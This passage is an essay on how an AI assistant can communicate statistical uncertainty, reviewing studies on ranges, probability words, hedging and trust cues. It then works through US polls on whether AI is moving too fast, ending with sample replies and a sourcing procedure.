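In the largest replication, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about COVID-19 statistics in the spring of 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also read a range of 10% to 34%, and others read a sentence saying there was some uncertainty. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. The range lowered trust noticeably more in South Korea than elsewhere, but one country isn't enough to show why.

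In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read about daily deaths, either in the past week or in a forecast for the coming one. Showing a range again did not significantly reduce trust, and people trusted the forecast no less than the current figure. But people who saw the range rated the number of current deaths no more uncertain than people who didn't (3.70 against 3.72), so the range may have been harmless because readers overlooked it. This weakens the case for ranges, because a range that readers don't notice won't reduce their trust.

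Other teams have reached different conclusions. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. They also cite research in which stating the uncertainty in earthquake and climate projections raised trust. In another experiment they mention, a warning that an estimate of British GDP would probably change as new information arrived had no effect on trust in the source. The warning contained no numbers, but it gave a reason for the uncertainty, which may be why it didn't lower trust.

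### What readers take "likely" to mean

People differ greatly in how they interpret words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tries to solve this by defining such words as probability ranges. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

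The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked what probability each word conveyed. The answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when readers could look up the official meanings. Printing the numbers beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought the answers closer to the intended meaning and to each other. A later study in 24 countries found that adding the numbers helped in similar ways.

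Such misreadings matter most near the ends of the scale. If the panel means 90% and a reader understands 70%, the reader thinks the event has a 30% chance of not happening, three times what the panel meant. A lookup table did little to prevent this, so an assistant has to put the number in the sentence and can't rely on a help page to explain its hedges.

Assistants also read these words in other people's reports and may convert them into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gave 11 expressions of probability to 19 language models and compared their readings with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of human readers. Asking the models for an explanation made each model's answers steadier but made the models disagree more with each other. In a test of converting words to numbers and back, most models were consistent, but a few did no better than chance. An assistant that turns a report's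 "likely" into "about a 70% chance" therefore adds a number that another model might not have given. Keeping the report's word and adding its definition, if the report gives one, is safer.

### An 80% chance and 52% of the vote

Election forecasts give two percentages that look alike: a candidate's chance of winning and expected share of the vote. In a race between two candidates, the link between them is

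chance of winning = Φ((s − 50)/e)

where s is the expected share in percent, e is the forecast's typical error in points, and Φ gives the part of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard errors. For an expected share of 52% and a typical error of 2.4 points, the expected share is 0.83 standard errors above 50%, and the chance of winning is 80%.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column uses an error of 3.5 points, which is how far single late polls of American state races typically missed the result.

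| Expected share | Expected lead | Chance of winning, error of 2.4 points | Chance of winning, error of 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 2 points | 66% | 61% |
| 52% | 4 points | 80% | 72% |
| 53% | 6 points | 89% | 80% |
| 55% | 10 points | 98% | 92% |

A reader who mistakes an 80% chance of winning for a vote share will expect a landslide of 80 to 20, when the forecast is 52 to 48. Someone who instead reads the 52% as a chance of winning will think the race is nearly even, although the candidate has an 80% chance. The table also shows that the chance of winning depends on how much error the forecaster assumes. The same 52% vote share gives an 80% chance under one assumption and 72% under the other.

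In experiments that Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes published in 2020, people who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain about the result than people who saw a vote share, and many confused the two. In a game that imitated voting, lopsided chances also made participants less willing to pay to vote. The finding about confusion is firmer than the one about voting, because people vote in real elections for many reasons that a game leaves out.

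An assistant could easily cause this mistake by shortening a forecast to "A is at 80%", which leaves out what the number measures. A safer version is "The forecast gives A an 80% chance of winning, so A would lose about one such race in five. A's predicted vote share is about 52%."

### Hedges in AI answers

Readers of AI answers have to judge the assistant as well as the figure. In an early experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The other groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, written with no hedges, first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers added the hedges at random to both right and wrong answers.

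People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often than people who saw none, and they got more questions right, probably because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant. An assistant that writes "the evidence isn't clear" may influence readers less than one that writes "I'm not sure", although a non-significant result doesn't prove that the impersonal wording has no effect. The hedges improved accuracy even though they were unrelated to whether the answer was right. Hedges that matched the model's actual uncertainty should help more.

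The strength of a hedge also affects how people respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI answer after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | Share of the time people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

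Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase and a margin of error of up to 20 points. The order of "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for that. "I'm not sure" was the most common weakening phrase in the chat models' own output. If a model uses it for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, nearly everyone will disregard an answer that is probably correct.

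In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty is conveyed to readers. They calculated the model's internal confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs. The 301 participants saw only the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

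The models' internal confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. For readers of the standard explanations, confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at recognising right answers. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. An assistant that responds to uncertainty by writing more may therefore sound more reliable. However, these explanations mostly supported the answer, and a long list of caveats might affect readers differently.

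In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers were more confident in the answers when the phrase expressed more certainty. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, they found that readers had judged those answers considerably more accurately. This suggests that hedges that match a model's confidence can convey useful information, although the result was calculated from existing ratings and did not come from testing a working assistant.

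However, better judgement didn't produce better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. A hedge is therefore more useful with a next step, such as a link to a second poll on the same question.

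### Links, highlighting and confidence labels

Assistants can also signal reliability through page design. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. They varied the presentation of each answer but not its wording. The table gives the effect on trust, measured on a seven-point scale, compared with a plain AI answer.

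| Presentation | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Links to references | +0.09 |
| The same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02, not significant |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.01, not significant |
| Coloured highlighting of well and poorly supported statements | −0.16 |

The effects are small, but the result for links is troubling because replacing one reference in some answers with a broken link or an irrelevant page didn't significantly change readers' trust. Readers who had links spent about six seconds longer on each answer but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones. If readers trust an answer with a broken link as much as one with a good link, they will probably also trust an answer with a working link to an aggregator's table of made-up polls.

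Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because no version used only green, the colour for well-supported statements. Answers had either both colours or only orange, which marked claims that conflicted with other evidence online. Trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange than with both. If the two versions were about equally common, highlighting in both colours barely reduced trust. Some of the drop in trust from orange was also warranted, since the researchers had put it on disputed claims.

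*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, combines eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American AI users and an experiment with 5,151 more. Several of its authors worked at Meta at the time. In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of one AI answer, either right or wrong, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for its sources, cautious or confident wording, or nothing extra.

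Participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong medical answer gave a maximum dose about three times too high. Confidence signals made the same difference, with ratings of 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the difference between the types of indicator disappeared, but the answer's correctness still had an effect (d = 1.94 for trust).

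These effects may be small partly because participants looked at only one screenshot and had nothing to decide, whereas those in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had to answer questions. But Warren and colleagues also found that interviewees interpreted the word "confidence" differently. They variously took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or the share that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

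"85% confident" is a poor label for a poll figure because readers can't tell whether it describes uncertainty in the poll or in the assistant's reading of it. An assistant can avoid this ambiguity by giving a range for the poll's uncertainty and describing how it checked its reading, as in "I checked this against the pollster's own table."

In the survey, people checked AI answers mostly by searching for more information or looking at the sources. Asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. People considered it most important to know when an AI had low confidence in its answers on health (79%), legal matters (77%) and finance (72%). Yet the experiment suggested that confidence indicators had less effect on the medical answer, which people trusted less regardless of the label.

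### The objection that caveats backfire

The evidence mostly contradicts the worry that constant caveats will teach people to distrust everything, though people might still learn to ignore the caveats. Ranges reduce trust in a figure only a little and trust in its source hardly at all, and the first-person hedges in the medical experiment left people better informed. The exceptions are blunt statements of uncertainty that give no size or reason. Readers who see "There is some uncertainty about this figure" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's 52%" know to discount the figure but not by how much.

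The second fear has more support. Readers overlooked the word "estimated", failed to distinguish wide ranges from narrow ones and, in the British COVID-19 study, seem to have missed the range altogether. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people stop noticing caveats after seeing them for months. Most participants saw one text, and even the longest experiments had only about 40 questions. But a caveat on every answer can't help readers tell good answers from bad ones, which is reason enough to use caveats selectively.

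The evidence favours giving ordinary readers the figure followed by a range. Adding a few words on what the range means for the claim is a sensible precaution, though less well tested. When the assistant is unsure of its own reading or memory, a first-person hedge is better, and it should name what the assistant couldn't check. For health and money, where a label seems to change little, the assistant should give the reader something to act on, such as the official dose or a second source.

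Much less evidence exists on the caveats that matter most for polls. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. Their experiments and those of van der Bles and colleagues tested the direct kind. A warning that a survey used volunteers, or that its pollster has no track record, is indirect and can't be expressed as a range. Judging by the results for the explicit sentence, such a warning may reduce trust more than a range does, which would be appropriate for a survey like the withdrawn one on churchgoing.

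These experiments also don't show what specialists need, because they sampled the general public. A statistician may well prefer "±3.5 points at 95% confidence, design effect 1.68" to plainer wording, and an assistant can provide it when the user's question shows statistical knowledge.

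## A worked answer: do Americans think AI is moving too fast?

If a user asks whether Americans think AI is moving too fast, an assistant can say yes, but giving a percentage is harder. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), published on the website Tech Policy Press, compares five national polls. Depending on the poll, 55% to 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop. Each poll had a margin of error of at most 3.5 points, so two assistants that each found a different poll could give confident answers 22 points apart.

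| Sponsor and pollster | Dates, 2026 | Sample | Margin | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | ±3.4 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly, 7% don't know |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | ±2.9 | Whether AI technology was "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
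| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | ±3.5 | What AI companies should do: stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster, 4% no answer |
| CBS News, YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | ±2.5 | What AI companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% current pace, 7% speed up |
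| Fox News, Beacon Research and Shaw & Company | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | ±3 | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" was moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly, 1% don't know |

The margins aren't strictly comparable. Fox's ±3 matches the textbook formula for 1,005 people, so it seems to leave out the design effect, while the other four margins are all wider than the formula gives. YouGov (2026) says it selects respondents for the Economist polls from its opt-in panel, and it presumably does the same for CBS, so the Economist and CBS margins depend on assumptions about volunteers. But correcting for these differences would change a margin by only a point or so, which is small compared with the 22-point gap.

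### What the wording does

Quinnipiac and CBS each asked adults in September what AI companies should do, offering four options from stopping to speeding up. The margin of error for the difference between their results is √(3.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 4.3 points, and the observed difference is five times that.

The most likely cause is the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" in Quinnipiac's question, which makes stopping sound temporary and keeping the current pace sound like skipping the safety check. CBS gave no reason for stopping or slowing down, and only 12% chose to stop, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's poll. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it". That is a fair summary of the answers to CBS's question, but nearly a third of Americans would apparently accept a stop if it lasted only until someone had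 evaluated the systems' safety.

Wording may not explain all of the difference between the polls. Quinnipiac uses live telephone interviewers, while YouGov surveys people online, and some people answer differently when they speak to a person. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to give each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

Other polls fit the pattern, though. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox poll, eight in ten voters chose a careful approach to AI that manages the risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Six weeks later, when Fox offered "about the right pace" as an option, 59% said AI was moving too quickly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these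 slowed development. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82% of likely voters agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled. The three higher figures all come from questions that mention safety or risk. Those questions differ from "is it too fast?", but they aren't unfair, because "should we slow down for safety?" may be closer to the choice a government faces.

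People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down. YouGov's two polls show this best, because the same company ran both about two weeks apart. The table gives the share who said "too quickly" in the Economist poll and the share who chose "stop" or "slow down" in the CBS poll.

| | Too quickly | Stop or slow down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 82% | 68% | 14 points |
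| Independents | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Republicans | 59% | 41% | 18 points |

The Economist figures cover registered voters and the CBS figures cover all adults, but the gap is similar in every group, so a different mix of parties can't explain it. Some Republicans may dislike the pace and still not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones continue. An assistant that treats the two questions as the same could report that most Republicans are worried about the pace or that most are not, depending on which poll it read.

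Whether a poll offers "not sure" as an answer can change the result by more than the margin of error. YouGov (2026) reported in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Three weeks later YouGov (2026) reported 65%, 22% and 1%. The 6-point fall in "too fast" is larger than the margin for the change, which is about 4.9 points because the toplines for the first poll (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) and the second (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) both give a margin of ±3.5. But the first set of answers adds up to 100% and the second only to 88%. Apparently about 12% of people gave no opinion in the second poll, probably because only that version let them. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 65/88, or 74%, which is 3 points higher than in the first poll. This comparison assumes that the undecided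 would have split like everyone else, and they may not have. Still, the two polls give very little evidence that Americans warmed to AI in May.

Agreement between polls can be just as accidental. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure. If both polls excluded unsure respondents, Pew's figure would be 75% and AP-NORC's would be 65%.

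The easiest mistake is to confuse whether AI is developing faster than people expected with whether it is developing too fast. In March, 51% of adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of them may have welcomed that pace. An assistant that read the 51% as "too fast" and compared it with the same pollster's 77% in September would wrongly report a 26-point rise in six months.

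### When averaging makes sense

The five headline results have a simple average of 65%. The standard way of combining estimates gives more weight to the more precise ones, in proportion to 1/m², where m is the margin of error. The combined margin is

m = 1/√(1/m₁² + 1/m₂² + … )

For the five polls this gives 63%, with a margin of ±1.3 points. The 63% doesn't measure anything, because no poll asked a question to which it is the answer. Adding a sixth poll with a tougher question would change it even if opinion stayed the same. The small margin is misleading because it makes this look like the best-measured number in the section.

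Statisticians can check whether polls differ by more than chance. The check takes each poll's distance from the combined figure, divides it by the poll's standard error (the margin of error divided by 1.96), and squares the result. If five polls measured the same thing and differed only by chance, the five squares would add up to about 4 on average, and to more than 9.5 only one time in twenty. For these polls they add up to about 129. The check is good at showing when polls don't measure the same thing, but it can't prove that they do, since two questions can get the same answer for different reasons.

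Averaging polls is sound when pollsters asked the same question, with the same answer options, of the same population, at about the same time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center combined two parts of its summer survey on AI, conducted a few weeks apart. The parts had 652 and 668 respondents, with margins of error of ±4.97 and ±4.88 points. The combined sample of 1,320 had a margin of ±3.48 points, which matches the formula. Averages of election polls mostly meet these conditions too, because nearly every pollster asks which candidate people will vote for. But averaging doesn't remove any biases the pollsters share.

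An assistant can summarise the five AI polls without averaging them. In each poll, more than half the respondents gave an answer on the "too fast" or "slow down" side, and even the lowest result, 55%, is still above half after subtracting its margin of error. Between 1% and 8% in each poll wanted AI to go faster or thought it was too slow. This pattern hardly depends on how the questions were worded, so it is more useful than a pooled percentage.

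The 55% to 77% range covers only those five polls. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who ran for Congress and became a top target of the AI industry. The assistant should name the sponsor, even though a reader would expect it to publish a high figure and this one is below the range. The assistant should also write "in five polls" rather than "polls show", because it can rarely be sure that it has found every poll.

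### Three replies

The shortest reply an assistant might give is a single percentage.

> Yes, 77% of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

It's easy to write this sentence after reading Hendrix's article, which lists Quinnipiac's 77% under a title about AI moving too fast. But Quinnipiac didn't ask respondents whether AI was moving too fast. Replacing 77% with AP-NORC's 64% would make the sentence true, but readers still wouldn't know when the poll took place or that a differently worded poll got a very different result.

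A nervous assistant might write this instead.

> Public opinion on AI is complex, and any survey of it calls for caution. Results can vary with sampling, question wording, timing and who chooses to respond. Some surveys suggest that many Americans may be concerned about how quickly AI is developing. Some report figures of around 64%, although other polls have found higher or lower numbers. Views may also differ by age, party and familiarity with the technology. You may want to consult several sources before drawing conclusions.

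Every sentence is defensible, but the reply is worse than the corrected single percentage. It runs to 93 words without answering yes or giving a pollster or date. It lists question wording as one hazard among several, though wording is the main reason these polls disagree. The phrase "higher or lower numbers" doesn't show how much the polls differ, since it could describe 63% and 65%.

A better reply is shorter.

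> Yes, most do. In five national polls this year, 55% to 77% said AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The pollsters asked different questions, which probably explains most of the spread. In AP-NORC's poll of September 24–28, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (61% to 67%, from sampling error alone).
>
> Original polls: AP-NORC, CBS News/YouGov, Economist/YouGov, Fox News, Quinnipiac

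Each name in the last line would link to the pollster's own page. The rest of the reply is 60 words long, and the first three give the right answer. The range from sampling is in numbers because readers tend to overlook words like "about". The reply includes "probably" because nobody has tested the wordings against each other on the same sample.

### One number, a spoken answer and a research brief

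Some users want one number, perhaps for a slide. The assistant can give them this.

> 64%, from AP-NORC's poll of adults in late September. Polls with other questions found 55% to 77%.

The AI system should choose the poll for reasons that don't depend on the result. AP-NORC asked nearly the same question as the user, covered all adults instead of only registered voters, recruited its panel at random and interviewed them recently. It also has the largest sample of the five. Its result of 64% is near the middle by coincidence, and picking the middle result would be a bad rule because the middle depends on which polls the search turned up.

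A listener can't click on a link or look back at a bracket, so a spoken answer needs fewer figures and more names.

> Yes, most do. In September, the Associated Press and NORC found that nearly two in three adults thought AI was developing too fast. Other polls asked different questions, and their figures ranged from just over half to about three quarters. I can send you the links.

In a research brief, the assistant has room to keep the questions apart.

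Fox News found in January that 59% of registered voters thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought so in late September, and The Economist and YouGov found that 71% of registered voters did in early October. These figures don't establish that the share rose, because the polls differ in wording, population and sampling method. In September, CBS News and YouGov found that 55% of adults wanted AI companies to stop or slow down. Quinnipiac found 77% that month, using a question that linked both options to evaluating safety.

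The brief should also give the full wording, sponsors and margins in a table, and include Pew's result and the one Gold reports. A policy researcher would want to know that, according to Gold's article, AI came last when voters rated 13 issues by how much they cared about them. Even if most people think AI is moving too fast, they may not base their votes on it.

### The procedure in order

1. Find the original. The assistant should open the pollster's own page and read the question with all its answer options. Blockchain News (2026) shows what can happen otherwise. It describes a Fox News poll of 1,200 registered voters, with interviews from January 28 to February 1. This appears to be the January poll, for which Fox News (2026) gives 1,005 voters and January 23 to 26. Small changes creep in even close to the source. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence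 is developing too fast*, the AP's own story about the AP-NORC poll, turn "not developing fast enough" into "too slow", which is harmless here but might not be for another question.
2. Check who made the figure and whether it still stands. This means tracing it to a firm that really interviewed people, which would have been the hard part with Wedgewood, and searching for a withdrawal, as with the church survey. If the sponsor has a stake in the result, the reply should name it.
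3. Keep the population and the date. Hendrix describes all five results as shares of "American adults", although two of the samples were registered voters. The Fox poll was eight months older than the others, so a reply that calls all five "recent" would be wrong about one.
4. Give the range that fits the claim. A lead, a change or a subgroup needs its own margin instead of the published one. For several polls with different questions, the range runs from the lowest result to the highest, and the assistant shouldn't call that spread a margin of error.
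5. Round to what the data support.
6. Separate the source's doubt from the assistant's. "AP-NORC's margin is ±2.9 points" is about the poll. "I took the Economist figure from a news article and couldn't open the original table" is about the assistant, and it tells the reader which number to check.

The order saves work as well as mistakes, since there is no point in calculating a careful range for a poll that somebody invented.

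### How far to round

If an assistant rounds a poll result to the nearest r points, it adds an error anywhere from −r/2 to r/2, with a standard deviation of r/√12. The total standard error is √(SE² + r²/12), where SE is the poll's own standard error. For AP-NORC's 64%, SE is 2.9/1.96, or about 1.5 points.

| Rounded to the nearest | Error from rounding | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.3 | 1.5 |
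| 5 points | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 points | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Rounding to whole points therefore adds almost no error, and a decimal place would add no useful information. Rounding to the nearest ten roughly doubles the error. Pollsters still round this coarsely in prose. Fox wrote "3 in 10" for 33%, and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, wrote "a quarter" for AP-NORC's 27%. This does little harm when the exact figure is nearby, but an assistant may see only the sentence. If it converts Pew's "roughly two-thirds" back into a number, it will report 67% when the result was 63%. It should instead take the exact figure from the table and round it once.

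Microsoft advises designers of AI products to match the precision of numbers to the precision of the system's performance. It recommends ranges, rounded numbers or words like "approximately" to show that a system may make mistakes, and warns that too little precision can make users underestimate the system. This advice suits an assistant's own estimates well, but the assistant shouldn't apply it directly to a poll figure it has copied. If it rounded 64% to "about 60%" to signal that AI can be wrong, the reader would lose the pollster's actual result and might blame the poll for the vagueness. The assistant should keep the 64% and separately state any doubt about having read it correctly.

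OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave on every subject. A general principle of honesty or well-calibrated confidence can support the six steps but can't replace them. An assistant could be honest, and rightly confident that it had read the page correctly, but still present 77% as the answer to a question Quinnipiac didn't ask.

### Length, unwanted caveats and evasion

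At 60 words, this answer is six times as long as the single percentage and takes about 12 seconds more to read at ordinary speed. People want short answers, and the extra time adds up over millions of them, but readers can stop early because the answer comes first. If space is tighter, the sentence about AP-NORC can be cut before the range, which at least shows the reader that there is more than one number.

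Other users will ask for no caveats. The assistant can respect that by writing "64% (AP-NORC, September 2026)". The pollster and date identify the number, so I don't think most users would count them as caveats.

The answer can also leave out the margin of error, since anything from 61% to 67% is still "most". It should include the margin when it could change the conclusion, as it could for Annenberg's 52%.

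The more serious worry is that an assistant told to express uncertainty will use it to avoid answering, especially on a subject that divides the parties. The 93-word reply does this. One test of a caveat is whether it would fit any other poll equally well. "Polls only capture a moment in time" would, so it doesn't help the reader interpret these five polls. "The pollsters asked different questions" is more useful because it explains most of the disagreement among them.

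The assistant should begin with "yes", because whether most Americans think AI is moving too fast is a matter of fact, and majorities in all five polls said it is. The assistant can report this without saying whether they are right, which is a matter of judgement on which it may have good reason to hold back.
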